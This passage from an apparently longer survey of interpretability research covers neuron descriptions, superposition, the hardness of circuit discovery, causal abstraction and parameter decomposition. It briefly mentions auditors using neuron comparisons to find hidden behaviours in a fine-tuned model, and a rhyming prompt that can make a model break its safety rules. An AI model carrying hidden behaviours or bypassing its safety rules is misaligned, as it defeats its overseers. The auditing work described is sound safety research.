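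To count a neuron's functions, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later neurons use its output. They grouped the resulting small circuits into "modes", each with its own computational function. Most neurons had a single mode or one dominant mode. Two subjects that seem unrelated to a reader count as the same mode if the neuron handles them in the same way. Some neurons remained polysemantic. For example, one neuron responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

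The researchers also ran this part of the analysis on random directions. Without this baseline, it's hard to tell whether a method has found something special about neurons or would find tidy groups anywhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that common interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which standard brain-imaging analysis appeared to find responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. Comparing neurons with random directions supports the case for neurons only if the random directions yield more modes, or less coherent ones.

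For the main tests, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each one. The researchers then used the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A second model received the description and had to say whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token where it was strongly active. Substituting these estimates undid 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.
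- **Writing new text.** A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

A vague description can get a high detection score because random text is usually about something else. The description "places in the American West" would separate most passages about Colorado from random ones, but not from passages about Utah.

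Accuracy on a test also doesn't show how reliable a positive prediction would be in ordinary text. Suppose the neuron is active in 1% of passages and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron is active. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only about 16% of its positive predictions would be right.

The text-writing test shows that a description identifies something that strongly activates the neuron, but not that the description is complete. A description that mentioned only Colorado could pass without including tornadoes. Simulation is the most informative of the three because it measures whether the estimates can partly replace the neuron's actual activations. But it covers only strong activations, and a good score for one neuron doesn't show what would happen if estimates replaced thousands of neurons at once.

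### Looking at what neurons write

A neuron can respond to many different inputs and still contribute the same thing to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gave more weight to this contribution than earlier surveys had. Shone and Dunlap did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, separately from Goodfire.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct helps the model produce "John" both when a prompt is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John". The neuron has the simple effect of making "John" more likely, even though the inputs that activate it concern two unrelated subjects.

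Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. The 1% covers what a neuron adds on a single occasion, so it doesn't include neurons that do different jobs in different contexts. Looking only at what a neuron adds can also leave out part of the explanation. In the case of the John neuron, explaining why the model says "John" on a particular prompt still requires explaining how the model recognised the password cracker or the Gospel.

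They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. That simplifies a full account, because the same output vector doesn't need a new interpretation at every layer.

Facts were less compact. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. The explanation of one fact may therefore have many parts, even when each part makes sense.

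A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons selected to detect harmful text generally did so better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Comparing neurons before and after further training also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. For these uses, researchers need to find a few relevant neurons but don't need to understand how the rest of the model works.

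### Larger models need more neurons for each prediction

The 2.9% result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many of the most active neurons each model had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

As models get larger, they need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The total number of neurons grew 36-fold, however, so the number needed per token still rose about twentyfold. The same rise appeared in all four families of dense models, which don't divide their MLP blocks into experts:

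| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These numbers are far larger than the roughly 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed for subject-verb agreement. Their circuit had to preserve only the model's preference for one verb over another, while the neurons kept in this test have to preserve its predictions of every token. A better ranking of neurons might also lower the counts, because a strongly activated neuron doesn't always matter to the output.

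The group also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% excludes the model's "shared expert", which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting it raises the share of active neurons kept to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, including those in the shared expert, the model needed 12%, which is still sparse.

Some of the apparent selectivity may also come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons in the experts looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sent them. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. So in those models, much of the extra selectivity came from sorting the tokens. The group hasn't run this check on the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

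### From readable neurons to a readable model

Critics pointed to the gap between neurons and whole models soon after Cammarata's essay appeared. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and thought it left the hard problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a leading model's workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and he thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

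Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a longer summary of the same report. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that he thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

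The November studies include measurements and predictive tests, which partly answer the objection that the claim is a hunch. They do less to answer the other objections. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because someone can know what most neurons respond to without being able to explain how those neurons produce a particular answer.

Cammarata accepts part of this. According to the longer summary, he thinks some people have taken his claims too far, doesn't consider the work a full solution, and sees the importance of combinations of neurons as an open question. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that no one outside the companies knows whether the methods work on their unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to carry over.

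The number of neurons is one obstacle. Ten-word descriptions of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a token would total almost 3 million words, and would leave out how the neurons affect each other. A reader could reuse the descriptions for other tokens, but would have to work out which ones matter each time. Li and Subramani found that few neurons recur in a task's circuits from one prompt to the next.

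Small errors can also become important when many neurons act together, but they mostly cancel if they are independent. Suppose that 1,000 neurons each raise the logit of "are" relative to "is" by 1, and that the descriptions predict each contribution with a typical error of 0.3. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the total of 1,000 is about 9.5, or roughly 1%, compared with 30% for each neuron.

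But neurons often have opposing effects. The circuit for agreement in Pythia-1B, for example, contains neurons that make the correct verb less likely. If 520 neurons favour "are" and 480 favour "is", the net total is only 40, and the same error of 9.5 is almost a quarter of it. If the descriptions all err in the same direction, the error could reach 300 and make the prediction useless. Testing descriptions one neuron at a time can't show which of these cases applies.

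Readable neurons also don't rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models use superposition in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. She thinks that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. She also notes that Bushnaq and colleagues' method for splitting up a model's weights yielded fewer active pieces in the MLP blocks than there were neurons.

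Her argument about the residual stream is plausible given the sizes involved. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap. Even if each neuron had a clear function, many of the connections between neurons could still be accidental, like those that Turner and colleagues measured.

Researchers could test the descriptions together more directly by using them to simulate every neuron in one layer, then in several, and measuring how quickly the model's predictions get worse as more layers are included. Researchers already test transcoders in a similar way by substituting them for all of a model's MLP blocks. In 18L, this substitution often changed the predicted word on harder tokens.

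## Mathematical limits on finding and trusting short explanations

Although the output vectors of Llama 3.1 8B's neurons have to overlap in the residual stream, geometry allows the overlaps to be surprisingly small.

### Room for more features than dimensions

At most n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions. If small overlaps are allowed, the maximum number grows exponentially with n. One way to see this is to build vectors of length 1 by setting each entry to +1/√n or −1/√n at random. The overlap between two of them (their dot product) is the average of n random signs, so it is usually close to zero. The chance that its absolute value exceeds ε is at most 2e^(−nε²/2).

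N vectors form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is below N²e^(−nε²/2). If this is no more than 1, some choice of vectors must have no such pair at all. There is therefore room for at least

N = e^(nε²/4)

nearly perpendicular directions. For the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, this gives:

| Largest overlap allowed | Directions that fit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 |
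| 0.10 | at least 28,000 |
| 0.15 | at least 10 billion |
| 0.20 | at least 6 × 10¹⁷ |

All 459,000 neurons could have output vectors that overlap by less than 0.12. The formula gives only a lower bound on the number of directions that fit, and the bound is weak for smaller models. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, it guarantees 317 directions at an overlap of 0.10, fewer than the 2,304 that fit with no overlap.

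The harm from overlap between features depends on how many are active at once, not on how many the model stores. If k features with random directions in n dimensions are active at strength 1, reading an inactive feature gives noise of about √(k/n) instead of zero. With 40 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the noise is about 0.1, and a threshold removes nearly all of it. With 4,096 active features, the noise is about as large as the signal from an active feature.

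Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such arrangements. Their toy networks had to squeeze a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W and b are learned and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. In the smallest case, two features share one dimension, with W = [1, −1]. If only the first feature is active, at 0.6, the stored number is 0.6 and the output is (0.6, 0). If only the second is active at 0.6, the stored number is −0.6 and the output is (0, 0.6). Both are correct. If both are active at 0.6, they cancel and the output is (0, 0).

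Suppose each feature is active 1% of the time, independently, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sharing the dimension then gives an average squared error of about 0.00003, while storing one feature and ignoring the other gives 0.003, a hundred times as much. If both features are always active, sharing gives an error of 0.33, while storing one and guessing the other's average strength gives 0.08.

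The training results matched this reasoning. As Elhage and colleagues made features rarer, the networks switched abruptly from ignoring the extra feature to overlapping it with another. Overlap never helped networks without the ReLU. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the networks often represented features in opposite pairs, with each pair sharing one dimension, over a wide range of sparsity.

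The researchers suggest that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger, sparser ones. If so, the tangled computation would be a compressed version of one with simpler parts. However, the researchers chose the features and their sparsity themselves, and they say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

### Storing features is easier than computing with them

The exponential formula describes how many features a model can tell apart, but not how many it can compute. Each feature needs weights that determine when it is active, and a model with 8 billion parameters has too few to store separate instructions for 6 × 10¹⁷ features. Noise also matters more in a computation, because errors in each step carry over to the next.

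Computing in superposition is possible on a modest scale. Elhage and colleagues found small networks that calculated absolute values this way. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a construction in which layers of 21 neurons contain 64 separate circuits, about three per neuron, but only one circuit is active at a time. Neither example shows that language models compute in superposition, and Linsefors argues that their MLP neurons don't.

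### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Even if a model has a small circuit for a behaviour, researchers may not be able to find it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how quickly the work of finding such a circuit grows with network size. They considered multilayer perceptrons and treated single neurons as the parts of a circuit.

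In the basic version, the researcher has a network, one input and a number u, and wants a set of at most u neurons that gives the network's output when all the others are set to zero. Checking a proposed set takes a single run, but finding one is hard. Llama 3.1 8B has about 10⁷⁵⁷ possible sets of 200 neurons. That number alone doesn't make the problem hard, because a clever method might skip most of the sets, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. No known method for NP-complete problems stays practical on every large case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

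The problem stays hard even for shallow networks and small circuits. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can even guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem falls in a class believed to be harder still, because checking a proposed circuit is also difficult. With 40 yes-or-no inputs, there are about a trillion cases to check. This helps explain how a circuit can pass its tests and then fail on new sentences, as Drori's pronoun circuits did.

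A weaker goal, finding what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, is easy. Such a circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one known neuron whose removal changes the output. To find one, a researcher could put the neurons in any order and remove them from the front of the list. The full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, so removing some neuron along the way must change the result. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a neuron among 459,000 in 19 tests.

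The resulting circuit may be much larger than the smallest one that works. Suppose the output is correct if neuron A remains or if B and C both remain, and D does nothing. Removing A first doesn't change the output, but removing B then makes it wrong. The search therefore returns B, C and D, even though A alone would be enough. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular methods that remove one part at a time find circuits like this. This would explain why some circuits contain unnecessary parts and vary with the search settings.

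Backup mechanisms raise a similar difficulty. Confirming that removing any combination of components in a group leaves the output unchanged is hard in general, but manageable for a small group. The three name movers and eight backup heads in GPT-2 give 2,048 combinations, which a computer can test one by one. All 144 heads give about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations, too many to test this way.

These worst-case results show that some networks are hard to search. Trained language models could still have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often find unfaithful or inconsistent circuits. That evidence is indirect, since poorly chosen units or narrow test prompts could cause the same failures.

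Researchers also have practical ways around the theorems. They can translate the basic version of the problem into logical satisfiability, and existing solvers often work well on real cases. The proofs also require the circuit to reproduce the network's output, while experimenters usually accept a circuit that keeps 90% of a preference. Adolfi and colleagues leave open how much this relaxation helps.

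A simple mechanism can be hard to find. Ten neurons might be enough to produce a behaviour, but they would be one of 10⁵⁰ possible sets. So a large circuit alone doesn't show researchers whether the model is complex or the search missed a smaller circuit. The trained rankings of Arora, Acharya and colleagues did only slightly better than simpler ones on subject-verb agreement, but this doesn't prove that their circuits were close to the smallest possible.

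### Two correct explanations of one network

Adolfi and colleagues also proved that counting the circuits that reproduce an output is hard, so researchers who find one usually can't tell how many others exist. Even a single set of neurons can have more than one valid explanation.

Take a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. Its three hidden neurons are h₁ = a, h₂ = b and h₃ = ReLU(a + b − 1), and it answers 1 when h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is above 0.5. One explanation is that the network detects "only a" and "only b" and answers 1 if either is true. Another is that it detects "at least one" and "both" and answers 1 if the first is true and the second isn't. All four quantities are simple sums and differences of the neurons:

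| a, b | Only a (h₁ − h₃) | Only b (h₂ − h₃) | At least one (h₁ + h₂ − h₃) | Both (h₃) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An experiment can't decide between them, because each explanation passes every test of its own two quantities. The usual test is an interchange intervention, in which researchers replace one quantity with its value from another input and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. For example, they could take the value of "only a" from the input (1, 0) and put it into a run on (0, 1). The first explanation predicts 1, because both of its conditions are now true, and the network's sum is 2, which also means 1.

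Méloux and colleagues had already shown that many algorithms can fit the same network in this sense, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Méloux's team studied networks small enough to list the possible circuits and explanations, and found that a single algorithm could also fit several different parts of a network equally well.

Either account of XOR is good enough for predicting or controlling the network. The choice between them matters only to someone who wants to know which steps the network really takes, and that question has no known answer and may not have one at all. The same may be true of some of the disagreement between the rival accounts of addition.

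### When the translation does the work

An explanation of a network needs a translation between the activations and the quantities in the explanation. In the XOR example, the translation is a few sums and differences. Researchers usually allow only linear translations like these, but the general theory of causal abstraction, which defines when an algorithm counts as a summary of a network, also allows nonlinear ones.

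Sutter and colleagues proved that, without the rule, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves that task, given a few assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct, and every output must be reachable from every layer. The network also needs enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.

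The second assumption is the important one. Suppose an XOR network had only two hidden neurons, one for "at least one" and one for "both". Both neurons would respond identically to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no translation could recover "only a" from them, and the first explanation would be wrong. But if a layer distinguishes every input, a sufficiently complicated translation can compute anything that depends on the input, including quantities the network never uses. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost always meet this condition if the numbers have unlimited precision.

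They then trained such translations on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer neural network used as the translation gave almost perfect results on interchange interventions at every stage of the model's training, including the start, when the weights were random. The model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. This kind of translation also worked on two smaller models that never learned the task.

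The random model wasn't identifying the indirect object, so the translation must have been doing the work. The researchers found further evidence of this when they tested it on names that hadn't appeared in its training data, where it failed. An explanation's total length should therefore be

length of the algorithm + length of the translation

A one-variable algorithm is a short explanation only if the second term is also small. Otherwise, researchers can make any network look simple by moving its complexity into the translation. People who train classifiers to read information out of networks faced the same problem earlier, and some proposed counting the classifier's description length.

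Linear translations are much safer. In the same Pythia model, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* surveyed the evidence in 2025 and found no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, which gives some support for using linear translations. But researchers have mostly looked for linear representations, so they would probably have missed other kinds.

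Even a linear translation adds to the length of an explanation. Rotating the activations of just 16 neurons takes 120 numbers. Sutter and colleagues' linear translations were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. The XOR network also shows that requiring a translation to be linear doesn't guarantee a unique explanation.

### Measuring the length of a description

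Parameter decomposition tries to avoid separate translations by describing the model's own weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* proposes splitting the weights into pieces that must add up to the original weights. Each piece should be as simple as possible, and the model should need as few of them as possible on each input. These requirements are meant to make the description of what the model uses on an input as short as possible.

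The method recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons. But Apollo Research, where the researchers worked, acknowledges that the method needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together.

Bushnaq and colleagues' newer method works on a small but real language model with 67 million parameters. It splits each weight matrix into pieces that each read from one direction and write to one direction. A second network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training rewards a decomposition if the model's output stays the same when any combination of the unnecessary pieces is partly or fully switched off.

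The last condition prevents the method from omitting parts that cancel each other. If one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so a looser test could leave both out of the description. Removing only one changes the logit by 3, so both are necessary under the stricter test. Because no one can test every combination, the researchers tested random combinations and ones chosen to do as much damage as possible.

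The result had 9,972 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each token. Naming one piece out of 9,972 takes about 13 bits, so listing 205 takes about 2,700 bits, or about 1,400 if their order doesn't matter. The 205 pieces contain between 315,000 and 787,000 numbers, which is 1 to 3% of the 28 million weights the researchers decomposed.

This is short for a single token, but not for the whole model. All 9,972 pieces contain 15 to 38 million numbers, about as many as the original weights. Such a decomposition helps only if a person can briefly describe each piece's role.

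The short description also leaves something out:

| Pieces running | Loss | Share of original training needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Every piece with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With about 205 pieces per token, the model predicts as well as it did after 12% of its training. Adding the supposedly unnecessary pieces back at random strengths improves the predictions, so those pieces must still contribute.

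Some combinations of those pieces can also ruin the output. A 20-step search for harmful combinations produced a divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions. After 160 steps the divergence was 25, and the predictions no longer usefully resembled the originals. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable, but the result means the pieces are "unnecessary" only under the kinds of ablation that the method was trained on.

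These counts are in one respect more trustworthy than counts of transcoder features, because they depend less on how many parts the researcher makes available. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder features in use rose almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The method also needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same loss, although this advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective.

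The decomposition can also change which parts seem to belong together, so that several similar mechanisms in a description by heads become one in a description by pieces. In the model's second attention layer, one head attends mostly to the previous token, and others do so less. The researchers traced much of this behaviour to a single pair of pieces that spans several heads. When they removed that pair's contribution to the attention scores, attention to recent tokens collapsed in all of those heads.

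Still, no one has a definitive measure of how simple a piece is. In the construction with 64 circuits, eight circuits can add up to one piece that reads one direction and writes another, so the mixture looks as simple as any one of them. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty for pieces that are necessary too often, partly to break up such mixtures, but some pieces still seemed to do two unrelated things, depending on whether their input was positive or negative. The researchers nevertheless call their approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in an announcement narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026).

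### Short proofs and leftover noise

Proofs are a stricter test of an explanation, because a proof must account for whatever the explanation leaves out. In a study of compact proofs, Gross and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers, then proved a lower bound on the models' accuracy.

The simplest way to prove how accurate a model is is to run it on every input. If each input is four numbers with 64 possible values each, that takes about 16.8 million runs and gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof has to use an explanation of how the model works to cover many inputs at once. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that proofs based on more faithful explanations gave better guarantees for their length.

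Unexplained noise in the weights limited these proofs. Suppose the explained part of a model gives the right answer a lead of 3, and 100 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.1. If their signs are random, they typically change the lead by about 1, and the model is almost always right. But a proof that uses only the size of each term has to allow for all 100 being negative, which would subtract 10 and leave −7, a wrong answer. Calculating the terms individually can rule this out, but it makes the proof longer.

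These errors also compound when one uncertain step feeds into another. Interference between overlapping features could leave this kind of remainder, with terms too small to affect most predictions but too irregular to summarise. A short explanation of such a model's behaviour could work well in practice, even if every proof of it is long.

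## Whether the complexity is waste or organisation

Unexplained noise in a model's weights makes proofs longer and probably doesn't help the model. Researchers disagree about how much of the remaining complexity is also waste, meaning machinery the task never needed, and how much is organisation the task requires.

The argument for waste has three premises:

1. Training rewards accurate predictions and barely rewards economy, so a clumsy mechanism survives as long as it works.
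2. Engineers fix the number of layers, heads and neurons before training, whether or not a given prediction needs them all.
3. Gradient descent improves a network through small adjustments, so it tends to patch an existing mechanism instead of replacing it with a simpler one.

If these premises hold, a trained model should contain parts that repeat each other's work or divide it badly. Researchers should be able to remove or merge such parts with little loss of performance, and a different architecture or training objective should give a simpler model with the same abilities. Sparse training and Cammarata's retrained image classifier provide some evidence of this kind. Researchers can also test whether models make good use of their layers.

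### Whether models use all their layers

A transformer can't go back to an earlier layer while it predicts a token. A step that needs another step's result has to happen in a later layer, so extra layers should allow longer chains of steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* whether models build these longer chains or only spread the same steps over more layers.

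Earlier experiments had suggested that models could do without many of their layers. In 2024, Gromov and colleagues removed half of a network's layers with little effect on its MMLU score, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, though the network got worse at mathematics. Other teams found that skipping a layer or swapping two neighbouring ones also did little harm, again with mathematics as the main exception. But on a multiple-choice test a model only has to pick one of a few letters, so it can lose much of its precision and still pass.

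Csordás and colleagues therefore worked mostly with maths problems, and mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They first measured the ratio of the length of the vector each layer adds to the residual stream to the length of the stream itself. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers.

The architecture tends to make later layers' contributions smaller relative to the sum of the earlier ones. Suppose that every layer adds a vector of length 1, perpendicular to the sum so far. After 4 layers the sum has length 2, so the next layer's vector is half as long as the sum. After 64 layers the sum has length 8, and the next vector is only an eighth as long. Later layers could compensate with larger weights, but most training penalises large weights. This effect is gradual, so it doesn't explain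 a sharp drop.

The researchers then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this altered the layers after it. If Δ is what a later layer normally adds to the stream and Δ′ is what it adds after the skip, then

change = ‖Δ − Δ′‖ / ‖Δ‖

A value of 0 means the later layer doesn't depend on the skipped one. The researchers recorded the largest change across all tokens and prompts so they wouldn't miss a layer that matters only occasionally.

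Skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers much less and had almost no effect on the computations at later tokens, although it affected the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an earlier one did. The second half therefore seems to adjust the next-word probabilities in many fairly independent steps. When the researchers applied the unembedding matrix to the stream at every layer, the predictions also began to approach the final ones around the middle of the model.

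Later layers didn't matter more for harder problems. The researchers calculated a "depth score", the average layer number weighted by how strongly each layer affects later tokens. The score didn't increase with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of steps in questions that require several facts.

Finally, they trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the much smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, with the middle of one model corresponding to the middle of the other, so the larger model looked like a stretched-out version of the smaller one. If the larger model had used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, the maps should have predicted those layers poorly.

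These results suggest that models use their depth inefficiently, but the late layers still matter to the current prediction. Across 132 open base models, deeper ones tended to score higher, even after the researchers controlled for other differences in scale. The linear maps could also miss some new computation, because their error depends mainly on the directions in which activations vary most.

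Training may be partly responsible for the fixed depth. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths problems and examined four examples in detail. These models did use more layers for later steps, especially if they didn't also have to learn to predict the question, whose wording is hard to guess. On one set of longer problems, not training models to predict the questions raised accuracy from 41% to 48% for a standard transformer and from 36% to 63% for a design that reuses the same layers several times. Transformers therefore don't have to use a fixed depth, which supports the waste argument's claim that training and architecture cause some of the inefficiency.

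### Why many small mechanisms might work better

The argument for organisation has two premises. The first is that a model must contain a great deal of detail to predict ordinary text well, because it has to store facts such as the capital of Texas, which can't be worked out from a few rules the way sums can. The second is that many small mechanisms, each fitted to its own part of the task, handle this detail better than one central design could.

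Supporters compare this to a market. A planner could in principle decide what every factory should make, but would need knowledge that is scattered among millions of people. Prices let those people coordinate without anyone having all of that knowledge. The gradient plays a similar role in a neural network, because it measures, for each weight separately, how a small change would affect the error. On this view, there is no single simple algorithm behind a language model, just as there is no single plan behind a market economy.

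The analogy explains how a complicated model could arise, but not why it has to be complicated, since a messy search can end in a simple result. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network contains a much smaller one that could do about as well if trained alone, so extra size may mainly give training more chances to find a good solution. Markets also contain plenty of waste, so a model could resemble a market and still be more complicated than it needs to be.

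Supporters reply that there is always more to learn from text. If a general rule takes up a tenth of a model's weights, training will use the rest for less general rules and eventually for memorising facts, which should make a well-trained model hard to compress without loss. The neuron counts by inneratom-ai are consistent with this, since larger models needed more neurons for each token. Larger models also left a larger share of their neurons unused, which could be either spare capacity or neurons for other subjects.

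On a related view, a model is a large table of shallow circuits. Each prediction uses the few circuits that fit the context, and longer reasoning comes from chaining predictions as the model writes. One proposed reason is that gradient descent adjusts weights to do better on individual examples, which favours local fixes over general procedures that would help only across many situations.

The chain can pass through more than the written words. A token from a vocabulary of 256,000 carries at most 18 bits, but attention also gives later positions access to the model's internal activity at earlier ones.

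If models work like this, they should use about the same number of layers for easy and hard problems, as Llama does. Csordás and colleagues doubt that a fixed depth could handle the variety of the world unless the model learned different circuits for different situations. They suggest that a long tail of such circuits might help explain why larger models bring diminishing returns.

A model's fixed depth is consistent with both views. The complexity is waste if a longer chain of steps could replace many of the model's circuits, and organisation if the task consists of very many special cases. A pure table of special cases is unlikely, however, because Llama 3.1 8B reuses its addition neurons for calendar questions.

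### When the details stop mattering

Organisation might also be visible only at a larger scale. *Interpretability through two lenses*, an online essay, compares the study of features and circuits to biology and argues for adding an approach closer to physics. A gas contains a huge number of molecules, but a few variables such as temperature and pressure describe its overall behaviour. The essay cites evidence that different networks follow similar low-dimensional paths during training, and that linear maps can align their representations.

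Such regularities can be real without being good summaries, because a property that many models share doesn't necessarily predict what any one of them will write next.

David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell (2025) set a stricter standard in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. To count as emergence, a few coarse variables have to make the underlying detail unnecessary. If x is the full set of a model's activations and z is a short summary of them, one way to write this condition is

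P(output | z) ≈ P(output | x)

If z is a good enough summary of x, someone who knows z should learn almost nothing more about the output from x. For example, the temperature and volume of a fixed amount of gas are enough to calculate its pressure, and the positions of the molecules add nothing useful. An experimenter can test a proposed summary by changing the details of x while holding z fixed, and checking whether the output stays the same.

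By this standard, a system with many cooperating parts doesn't necessarily show emergence. The one-dimensional signal for singular or plural in Pythia-1B comes close to meeting the standard when the model chooses a verb form, but it doesn't predict anything else the model does.

A different objection, from a reader of the essay, was that a variable that averages over millions of parameters might not reflect the effect of a single rhyming sentence, which can sometimes make a model break its safety rules. A summary could work on ordinary prompts but fail on the ones that matter most for safety. The essay's author replied that features and circuits are useful too, and asked only for more attention to the alternatives.

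### A possible set of coarse variables

Anthropic's study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) may have found some variables of this kind. It describes a small set of internal representations that Claude models can report and reason with. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these representations to a person's conscious thoughts, as opposed to the brain activity that controls posture and breathing.

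The researchers found these representations with a tool they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer l, it averages how a small change in the residual stream h at that layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(l)

The average covers 1,000 prompts, which removes effects peculiar to any one of them. Multiplying a layer's activations by J(l) and then applying the unembedding gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later.

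Each vocabulary token therefore has its own direction at each layer. The "J-space" is the set of activations that are combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the model's spider and ant directions and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps made the intended new answer the model's top answer in 70% of trials in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

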